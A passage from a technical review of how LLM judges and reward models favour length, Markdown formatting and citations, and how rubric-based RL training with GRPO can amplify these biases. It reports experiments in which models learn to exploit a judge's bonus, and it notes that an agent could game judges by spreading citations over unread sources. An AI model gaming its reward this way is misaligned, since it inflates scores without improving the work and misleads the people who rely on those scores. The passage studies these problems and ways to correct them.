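If extra length carries useful content, readers should value it. The largest relevant set of human votes covers short, cited chatbot answers rather than reports. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where visitors asked their own questions, saw two anonymous answers from models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers to simple factual questions averaged 168 words, and answers to requests for analysis averaged 393.

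To estimate the effect of length, the researchers used a model in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta z)}}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the general strengths of the two language models, $z$ is the difference in length on a normalised scale and $\beta$ is the effect of length. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.334. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on that scale, it wins about 58 per cent of the time instead of 50. For simple factual questions, $\beta$ was 0.156, which corresponds to about 54 per cent. People therefore favoured longer answers more strongly when the question called for more than a fact, as this view would predict.

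The citation results are harder to reconcile with this view. Voters preferred answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. If most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have counted for much less. Voters seem to have favored answers that looked well researched, and they may have preferred longer answers for the same reason.

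Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so the length coefficient could also reflect other qualities that longer answers tend to have. To check that people were not voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but shows how much these preferences differ from person to person.

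The largest collection of human comparisons of full reports comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three of them judged each pair, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request. Two judges of the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs.

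The main analysis found that preferences depended heavily on the request, though it did not compare the lengths of preferred and rejected reports. A general set of criteria, written by people and applied to every report, identified the preferred one only 48.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Criteria generated for each question by a model trained on the human choices did so 65.7 per cent of the time. Since a single set of criteria did not suit all these requests, a single ideal length probably would not either.

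Lv and colleagues also used the learned criteria as a training reward and compared them with criteria written by GPT-5, keeping the agent and workflow the same. On DeepResearchBench, the learned criteria led to higher scores for comprehensiveness (48.3 against 41.1), depth (48.1 against 39.7) and readability (50.8 against 46.5). A reward based on readers' choices thus improved coverage without making reports harder to read, though a language model, not readers, gave the scores.

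These comparisons cannot show how people react to long, shallow reports, because the researchers removed such reports beforehand. Human reviewers and a language model discarded candidates with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or facts listed without coherent reasoning. The judges saw only the two best reports on each question. This filtering makes sense for learning fine distinctions, but it excludes the cases in which length and quality are most likely to diverge.

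In one of two smaller studies that collected expert ratings, Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports on 12 questions. The experts' ranking of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the share of criteria each report met, so they tended to prefer reports that covered more. The correlation was higher, at 0.83, with the benchmark's own score, which gives more credit to connected chains of facts than to the same number of scattered ones. This supports the idea that the amount of content matters to readers, and suggests that they also care about how it fits together.

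Han and colleagues had two subject specialists rate each of 45 reports, and evaluating a report took them an hour and a half on average. Their ratings correlated at 0.81 with the benchmark's quality scores when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and those scores showed almost no relationship with length across the 800 reports. The researchers did not compare the specialists' ratings with length directly, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people who read a report closely may reward length less than people who vote on a website.

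Even a careful rating doesn't show that a report is useful. A council member might rate a 7,500-word report on electric buses above a shorter one and still miss the sentence explaining that the depot's grid connection would take two years to upgrade. To detect that, researchers would have to give people reports of different lengths and test what they understood or decided afterwards. All four of these studies recorded preferences or ratings instead.

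## The view that judges favour length and formatting

Long, well-formatted reports could also score highly because the judge rewards length, headings, tables, bullet points, bold type and citations even when the content does not deserve the credit. Training would then teach the model to produce more of them. On this view, the remedy is to correct the judge and leave the rubric alone. Most of the evidence comes from judges choosing the better of two short chatbot answers. The bias may be smaller when a judge checks a research report against criteria, because that task is narrower.

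### Two ways to measure the bias

The more direct method gives the judge two versions of an answer with the same content, such as a comparison of two buses written first as a paragraph and then as a bulleted list. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, defines the bias as

$$b = P(\text{formatted version wins}) - P(\text{plain version wins})$$

If a judge picks the list in 70 of 100 pairs, picks the paragraph in 20 and rates the other 10 as ties, its bias is +0.5. A list can make a comparison easier to read, so a positive number does not prove the judge wrong. Researchers also need to know how often people prefer the list.

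The other method uses answers that people have already compared. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, calculate length bias as a gap in accuracy:

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer answer better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter answer better}}$$

If a judge agrees with people on 85 per cent of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 60 per cent of those where they preferred the shorter one, its length bias is 25 points. This method doesn't require rewriting any answers, but it can mislead if one group of pairs is harder to judge. For example, people may have preferred a short answer because the longer one contained a subtle error, which a judge could miss without favouring length.

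### Early findings on bold type, lists and vagueness

In 2023, Wu and Aji found that evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers containing bold type, lists or links, removed only that feature and asked several models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose the original about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5 per cent of the pairs for bold type, 87 per cent for links and 76 per cent for lists.

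*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added human judgements to its tests of three general-purpose language models and four reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers for quality. For each fault, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of the pairs given to the models.

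The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. Most of their preference for lists matched what readers wanted, since they differed from the human majority on only about 15 per cent of the list pairs.

They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues define as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. One vague answer lists several benefits of exercise without explaining any, while the specific version explains how exercise reduces one kind of fat. Vagueness is the fault in the study closest to superficial breadth. Most of the questions were about language technology and came from a collection of research questions, so their subject matter is also closer to a research report's than everyday chat would be.

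### Newer tests of length and formatting

Soumik compared five judges on pairs with identical content, one version in Markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type) and the other in plain prose. A separate set of 50 pairs tested length. The longer answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one but added no facts.

| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
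|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude strongly favoured Markdown but slightly preferred the shorter answer, so a bias towards formatting does not imply a bias towards length. All five judges could also recognise that extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 per cent of their length, the judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

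Two people compared 30 of the Markdown pairs and chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time on the same pairs. Unlike the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they did not share the judges' preference. With so few readers and pairs, the difference between the studies could be due to chance, or people may like a simple list more than full Markdown formatting.

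*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, compared judges' preference for longer answers with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. The bias was clearest in pairs that people called a tie. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish.

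*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length bias in reward models too. It persisted in five high-quality models despite earlier attempts to remove it. The size of the bias varies so much between judges that a developer would have to measure it for the judge used in training. Many of the judges in these studies are older models, and current ones may behave differently.

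### Headings, lists and bold type compared

Testing Markdown as a whole does not show which part of it matters. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) estimated the effects of the parts separately, though for human voters instead of judges. They analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government website where people compare anonymous chatbot answers. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

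| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting held constant | With length and language also held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

Between two otherwise equal answers, an 11 per cent increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 53 per cent. Lists lost almost all their apparent advantage once the researchers accounted for the other features, and what remained was not statistically significant. Length was associated with an 8.3 per cent increase in the odds. These features tend to occur together in long answers, so the researchers could not fully separate their effects, and readers may have voted for something else that well-formatted answers had in common.

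Neither Soumik nor Zilinskas and colleagues measured the effect of tables separately. This gap matters because a research report may use many tables. A table can make ten bus models much easier to compare, but it can also make three thinly researched figures look complete.

### Citations

Miroyan and colleagues found that people who voted on short web-search answers preferred those with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. Language-model judges do not clearly share this preference. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed researchers' comparisons of 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions, then asked four language models to judge the same pairs.

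None of the four significantly favoured answers for having more citations. One of them, Skywork, which its developers had trained specifically as a reward model, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more. What the judges did reward was variety. Hou and colleagues measured this as

$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Ten citations of the same page give a diversity of 0, and ten citations of ten different pages give about 3.3. An increase of one standard deviation made the judges 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to choose an answer, but made the researchers only 1.8 points more likely. An agent could exploit this by spreading its citations over many sources, whether or not it had learned anything from them.

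The judges could not open the sources, so they could assess the references only by their appearance. In a second, much smaller set of 169 pairs, Hou and colleagues altered one answer's reference list and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made every judge less likely to choose that answer. Pairing titles with the wrong web addresses, an error a reader would discover only by following the links, had much less effect.

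On the same 169 pairs, three of the judges favoured longer answers by 6 to 11 points per standard deviation, while the human experts favoured them by 21 points. In the larger set, the researchers showed no significant preference for length, so whether judges favour length more than people do depends on which group of people they are compared with.

### Judging long reports

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. They sorted the texts in each of six datasets into four groups by length and measured how often four judges without a rubric agreed with experts.

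Judges' accuracy fell with length on a new set of 640 research reports, on the scientific surveys and on long chains of reasoning. It was highest in the second-shortest group on an older set of 200 research reports in Chinese. It did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better with longer texts. Length therefore does not affect accuracy uniformly, even within research reports. A fall in accuracy also does not show that a judge favours long texts, since a judge confused by them would make errors both for and against them.

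One of their examples does fit the claim about appearances. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software's syntax and other general topics but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another example, the same judge overrated a 14,000-token report because it confused two similarly named technologies. A judge can therefore overrate a long report either because it favours length or because it lacks knowledge of the subject.

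In *RubricAtlas*, a 2026 benchmark for research agents, two judges scored the same reports, and the gap between their scores varied with report length. The judges must therefore differ in how they treat length or something that accompanies it.

### Looking informative

Judges may respond more to what accompanies length than to length itself. Zou and colleagues studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image does not show the name, while the other gives a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

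To measure this preference, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed, whether or not it was true. They then calculated an accuracy gap like the one for length. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3 per cent of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3 per cent of those where they preferred the less informative one. This gap of 59.0 points was much larger than its length bias of 32.9 points.

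Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's gap shrank but was still 44.6 points. GPT-4o both sorted the answers and judged them, so its own preferences may have inflated the result. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B also had gaps of 34 and 40 points.

If judges of research reports behave similarly, forcing every report to the same length would leave much of the problem unsolved. A report of the required length could still give the wrong transformer model, price and delivery date. The judges' bias in the image study also grew, by up to 18.6 points, when the researchers withheld the image. A judge that reads a report without opening its sources is in a similar position, since it can see how detailed a claim is but often cannot check it.

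### How a small bias becomes a habit

Training can turn a judge's slight preference into a habit that appears in nearly all of a model's reports. Suppose a model writes 16 reports on the buses, all with equally good analysis, and half of them use bullet points. The judge scores a point slightly more leniently when it has its own bullet, so the bulleted reports score 0.62 and the others 0.60. GRPO's normalisation turns this 0.02 gap into an advantage of +1 for the bulleted reports and −1 for the others.

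Real reports also differ in content, which usually changes their scores by more than 0.02, but over many questions those differences largely cancel out, while the judge's leniency always shifts scores in the same direction. If each update raised the odds of using bullets by 2 per cent, a model that started with them in 20 per cent of its reports would use them in about 93 per cent after 200 updates. The size of the bias mainly determines how quickly the use of bullets spreads. Once every report uses them, the bias no longer favours one report over another, so the pressure stops. The pressure towards length has no such end point, because one report can always be longer than another.

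Formatting is also easy to change. To analyse winter range better, a model has to find new evidence and reason about it, and what it learns may not help with the next question. Adding headings requires no research and works on every topic. If the model already uses headings in some answers, it doesn't have to discover them during training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 70,000 pairs of answers, none containing bold type or lists. The model preferred answers with lists 51 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 50 per cent expected of an unbiased model. When the researchers added pairs favouring lists, amounting to 0.7 per cent of the data, that figure rose to 77.5 per cent. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

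They then trained language models on scores from reward models with this bias. The models used more bold type and lists, and the effect was strongest when the models kept generating new answers and having them scored during training, as in GRPO. Training on a fixed set of answers had a weaker effect because the model had fewer chances to learn what raised the score. The answers were chatbot replies, and the reward was a single overall score instead of a rubric.

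Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested amplification with a rubric reward and GRPO. They deliberately added a known bias to the judge:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. The researchers recorded both scores, so they could see when the model began to get the bonus without improving its answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on HealthBench's medical conversations.

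The results suggest that formatting is not always the easiest thing to learn. On the instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for particular words at about step 116, but did not begin exploiting one for a particular format until about step 301. On HealthBench, it did not learn to exploit the format bonus during the run. The required format was rigid, and even when asked directly, the model produced it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the words.

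Wang and colleagues also found that the model exploited a feature sooner if answers with that feature already tended to succeed at the task. A model would therefore pick up ordinary headings and bullets easily, since models use them often and they tend to appear in thorough answers. An unusual table layout would probably take longer to become common. Length should increase quickly under a coverage reward, because longer answers already meet more criteria.

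### Correcting the judge

Changing the judge's instructions is the simplest correction, but it has had limited success. When Hou and colleagues told their judges to disregard length, at least 97 per cent of decisions stayed the same. Soumik had judges reason step by step before choosing, which reduced the bias towards Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A prompt that combined this reasoning with scores on five general criteria, and presented each pair in both orders, left the bias almost unchanged, at 0.74 and 0.73. Soumik therefore recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them. This would stop judges from rewarding bold type, but also from crediting a table that helps the reader.

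Developers can also retrain a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a good answer is preferred to a worse one rewritten to exaggerate a particular fault. The mismatch between the reward models' preferences and people's fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, the mismatch rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, because the reward models had already matched people's preferences and the retraining overcorrected them.

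Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, then discarded the formatting score. This reduced the model's preference for lists from 92.5 to about 54 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting every training pair that contained formatting removed 57 per cent of the data and produced a weaker model.

Researchers can also try to counter the preference for length and formatting in the human data that reward models learn from. Lv and colleagues required their raters to read both research reports in full before comparing them. In their guidelines, they told raters not to treat length or the number of citations as a merit in itself, and to count headings and bullets only if they made a report more coherent or better suited to the request.

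### Checking criteria one by one

Much of this evidence concerns overall preferences, whereas a coverage reward depends on questions with definite answers, such as whether a report gives the price of both buses. Bold type should not change those answers. But scoring qualities separately does not guarantee neutrality towards formatting. ArmoRM, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested, scores several qualities separately and showed no preference for lists (50.5 per cent), but it scored the version with bold type higher 98 per cent of the time.

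Evidence from research reports also supports this argument. When Chen and colleagues gave judges a rubric, average agreement with experts rose from 55 to 71 per cent on the older set of reports and from 42 to 48 per cent on the newer set. Han and colleagues also gave their judge a detailed guide, and found that its scores were almost unrelated to length. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without a rubric preferred the shorter answers of the starting model. Judges with a general preference for length would have chosen the longer answers, although these judges had been told to count padding against an answer.

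A bias can still enter when a criterion leaves room for interpretation. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers that scored scientific papers separately for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. Rewriting a paper to sound more like a native English speaker's barely changed the first three scores, but four of the six reviewers scored it slightly higher for clarity. Rewriting it in a more confident tone had a larger effect on some reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version clearer ten times as often as it rated it less clear.

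Some grading checklists explicitly include criteria for formatting. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tests how well agents revise research reports, and its checklist penalises dense paragraphs without proper formatting and includes a criterion for parallel headings. A judge that rewards headings under such a checklist is following its instructions, and a less biased judge would reward them too.

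The checklist sensibly drops its item about tables when a report has none, but this can create a small incentive to add one. If the score is the share of items passed, a report that passes 14 of 20 gets 70 per cent. Adding one well-made table brings the item back, and the report now passes 15 of 21, or 71.4 per cent, whether or not the reader needed a table.

Bias has the most room when judges give an overall score for readability or presentation, because they are then giving the kind of general impression that the paired tests measure. Benchmarks of research agents often include such a score. If a developer also trains on it, the model can be rewarded for headings and bold type even when the judge grades every point of content correctly.

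## Length-adjusted scores and length penalties

If responses earn undeserved credit for their length, an evaluator can deduct points for length, and a trainer can build a similar deduction into the reward. These remedies are easy to apply because they don't require knowing why length earned the credit. Most of the evidence comes from short answers to factual and medical questions, and the main training experiment concerns a model's reasoning about audio recordings.

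### An allowance for each fact

Evaluators faced this problem long before they used language models as judges. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003) described a pilot test of eight systems on 25 questions such as "What is mold?". Human assessors listed the facts that an answer could contain and marked the vital ones. A score based only on recall, the share of facts found, would not have worked, because a system could get full marks by returning every document in the collection.

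The usual counterweight to recall is precision, the share of an answer's content that is relevant. To calculate it, the assessors would have had to count every fact in an answer, relevant or not, and a trial showed that they could not do this reliably enough to be practical. Voorhees used length instead. Each listed fact in an answer earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. For an answer of length $L$ with a total allowance of $A$, precision was

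$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le A \\ 1 - \dfrac{L-A}{L} & \text{if } L > A \end{cases}$$

The final score combined precision with recall $R$:

$$F = \frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where a higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Recall counted only the vital facts, but minor facts on the list also earned an allowance, so a system did not lose marks for including them.

Suppose a subject has five vital facts, and an answer gives four of them plus four minor ones. Its recall is 0.8 and its allowance is 800 characters. With $\beta$ at 3, the answer scores 0.80 at 1,000 characters and 0.73 at 2,000, so doubling the length lowers the score by less than a tenth. The longer answer would score 0.77 with $\beta$ at 5, the value in the pilot, and 0.53 with $\beta$ at 1.

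The choice of $\beta$ changed the ranking. The top system in the pilot averaged 936 characters per answer, and the fourth-place system averaged 165. When Voorhees gave recall less weight, the fourth-place system moved into first. She chose $\beta = 5$ partly because the assessors cared most about content and partly because length is a crude substitute for precision.

Voorhees planned to use the same method at that year's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated search systems. NIST's *Proceedings* list definition questions as one of three types that the organisers scored separately.

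A fixed allowance suits facts that fit in a phrase, such as a person's profession, but a single finding in a research report may need a whole paragraph. An answer that uses 300 characters to explain each of its eight facts has a precision of only 0.33, even if every explanation is useful.

### Estimating what length is worth

Regression adjustment estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. The best-known case is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), in which Dubois and colleagues adjusted a benchmark of chatbot answers. A judge compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system, and the researchers then fit a model of its verdicts. In simplified form, the model is

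$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \varphi z + d$$

where $P$ is the probability that the system beats the baseline, $\theta$ is the system's strength, $z$ is the difference in length, $\varphi$ is the effect of that difference and $d$ allows for the difficulty of the question. Next, they set $z$ to zero and recalculate the probability for every question. The average of these probabilities is the length-adjusted win rate.

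Suppose a system has a strength of 0.2, its answers are one unit longer than the baseline's, and $\varphi$ is 0.4. On a question of average difficulty, it wins 65 per cent of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 55 per cent, so length accounted for two-thirds of its apparent lead.

This adjustment made the benchmark harder to exploit. One model's raw win rate ranged from about 23 to 64 per cent depending on whether it was told to be brief or verbose, but its adjusted rate ranged only from about 42 to 52 per cent. The adjusted ranking also correlated more strongly with a ranking based on human votes (0.98 instead of 0.94).

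The adjustment penalizes padding, but it also removes credit for the useful content that longer reports typically add. Suppose that 1,000 extra words typically add content worth 3 points and also gain 1 undeserved point from a lenient judge. The regression estimates the effect of length at 4 points and subtracts all of it. A report that fills the extra words with repetition gains 1 point and loses 4, so it ends up 3 points worse off. A report that uses them as well as most reports do gains 4 points and loses 4, so it gets no credit for the useful content it added.

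This could matter a great deal for research reports. Length and coverage rose almost together across the seven models that Huang and colleagues ran with the same search tool, so a regression could attribute to length an effect that is partly due to the models' ability.

### Adjusting around a reference length

One way to avoid confusing length with ability is to make the same model write both short and long answers. OpenAI did this for HealthBench Professional (2026), a benchmark based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how fast scores rose with length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores adjusted in this way for four versions of HealthBench, using the formula

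$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - r\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in characters and $r$ is the deduction for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. On a scale of 0 to 100, the deduction is 2.99 points for the main benchmark and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional.

| Model | Average characters, HealthBench | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
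|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

Adjusting scores for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last on the main benchmark and leaves the other four models in the same order. On HealthBench Professional, all five models keep their order, but GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.7 because its answers are about 500 characters longer.

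The deduction is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where all five models had raw scores of about 95 or 96 and extra length could add little. How much length helps therefore depends on the rubric and on how much of it the models already satisfy.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used a similar method for medical answers in Chinese. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of the same cases. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other. On a scale of 0 to 1, the score rose by an average of about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. For answers without a critical safety error, the adjusted score is

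$$S_{\text{adj}} = \max\left(0,\; S - 0.0000575\,(L-L_0)\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the median length of the ten tested models' ordinary answers. It was 1,151 characters for cases that stated the clinical question and 1,730 for cases that gave the model a full laboratory report. An answer with a critical error scores zero, whatever its length.

The adjustment left the ranking on laboratory reports unchanged. On the other cases, the rankings before and after the adjustment had a correlation of 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place on those cases when its score fell from 0.453 to 0.407, while Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

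Both studies compare each model only with itself, so differences in ability between models can't distort the estimate. But a model asked for more detail changes its content as well as its length, and some of the extra credit may be deserved, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They also estimated the rate from only two models, and on cases that stated the question it was 0.079 per 1,000 characters for one and 0.042 for the other. They therefore treat the adjusted scores as a check on how sensitive the results are to length, and say that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

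### The rate matters more than the reference length

A common objection is that no single reference length suits every question. For a straight-line adjustment, though, the reference length has no effect on the ranking. Raising it from 2,000 to 3,000 characters would add about 6 points to every model's HealthBench score and leave the gaps between them as they were. (It can matter slightly in the formula from Zhao and colleagues, because scores cannot fall below zero.)

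The objection applies more strongly to the penalty rate. On HealthBench, 500 extra characters lower the score by 2.99 points whether the user asked for a single dose or a comparison of several treatments, though the extra length may be necessary only for the comparison.

A developer also cannot apply the HealthBench rate to research reports. A 7,500-word report has roughly 45,000 characters, so it would lose about 257 points on a 100-point scale.

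Estimating a new rate from reports would help, but the relationship between length and score may not be linear. In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, rubric scores levelled off at about 1,900 tokens. A single rate fitted to all those systems would deduct too little for length differences among short reports and too much for those among long ones. An evaluator might still want to deduct points from long reports because they take more time to read, but that would be a decision about what readers value, not a correction for undeserved credit.

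### Length terms in training

The simplest way to limit length in training is a hard cap, which stops the model at a set number of tokens. Mahmoud and colleagues set theirs at 2,000. A cap doesn't penalize length below the limit, so answers can keep growing until they reach it. It can also cut a report off before the conclusion.

Asking for a particular length does not work reliably either. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, gave five models exact word targets for summaries, stories and other short texts. The models planned their answers first and made several attempts, but even the closest attempts missed the target by 18 per cent on average.

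A gradual penalty avoids the sudden loss of reward at a cap. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models on mathematics problems, deducts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the deduction linearly to a full point at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, so the model can learn that the answer is too long without having it treated as wrong. Like a cap, the penalty does not discourage length below its threshold, which the trainer has to choose.

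A trainer can also compare each answer's length with the rest of its group. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, adds

$$0.5 - \frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

to the reward of a correct answer, where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest answer can gain half a point and the longest loses half a point. Wrong answers can lose points for length but cannot gain any for brevity.

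This method needs no reference length, so it adapts to questions that call for long answers. But it measures only relative length. If every report on electric buses has between 1,990 and 2,010 tokens, the longest loses as much as it would in a group ranging from 1,000 to 3,000. One report is nearly always the longest, so the pressure to shorten continues even after all of them are too short. Trainers also have no simple way to label a research report correct, so they would need another condition for the bonus, such as a minimum rubric score.

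GRPO's normalisation creates a further risk for any penalty that applies at all lengths. Suppose four reports have the same rubric score and are 1,900, 2,000, 2,000 and 2,100 words long. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and after normalisation the shortest gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the longest about −1.4. A smaller penalty produces the same advantages, as long as it is not zero. On questions so hard that every report fails the same criteria, training would only teach the model to write less.

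### Audio reasoning with and without a penalty

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, tested what happens when a trainer removes a length penalty from a rubric-based reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose an answer. Its reward was

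$$R = 0.9a + 0.1f + 0.5S + 0.15\left(1-\frac{L}{256}\right)$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 for the correct format, $S$ is the weighted share of the criteria that the reasoning satisfied, and $L$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens.

The penalty rises at the same rate above and below 256 tokens, which the researchers call the target length. GRPO's normalisation cancels the constant part of the penalty, so 256 has no special role in the formula, and each additional 256 tokens lowers the reward by 0.15. If five criteria have equal weight, meeting one more adds 0.1 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for about 170 tokens. A correct answer adds 0.9. Because the training limit was 1,024 tokens, length could never lower the reward by more than 0.6, so a short wrong answer could not beat a long correct one that was otherwise equal.

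With the penalty, reasoning length stayed stable over 400 training steps. Without it, length grew and became unstable, and the researchers said it "exploded", although the 1,024-token limit still applied. When they rewarded only the answer and its format, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing. All three runs used GRPO, so the optimiser alone is unlikely to explain the growth. The growth appeared when the researchers added the rubric, even though some criteria generated during training described faults to avoid.

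The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three audio benchmarks for different weights on the length penalty.

| Weight of length penalty | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 0.10 | 77.7 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| 0.15 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.20 | 77.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a weak penalty allows too much reasoning and a strong one compresses it too much. The scores fit this conclusion, but the differences are small. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so the gains from the chosen weight of 0.15 are 8 and 12 more correct answers. A weight of 0.05 did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that chance explains some of the variation.

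The experiment is good evidence that a length term can stop runaway growth under a rubric reward, but it is weaker evidence about research reports. The correct answer was known in the experiment, so a penalty that removed reasoning the model needed would lower both accuracy and the reward. In a research report, the reward would rise if the penalty removed a useful explanation that no criterion required.

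Direct evidence from research agents is harder to find. For example, the reward Zhu and colleagues used for their agent has no length term.

### What a penalty removes first

A length penalty works well against repetition. If the bus report repeats its cost comparison in 300 words that satisfy no new criterion, those words only lower the report's score, so training should remove them.

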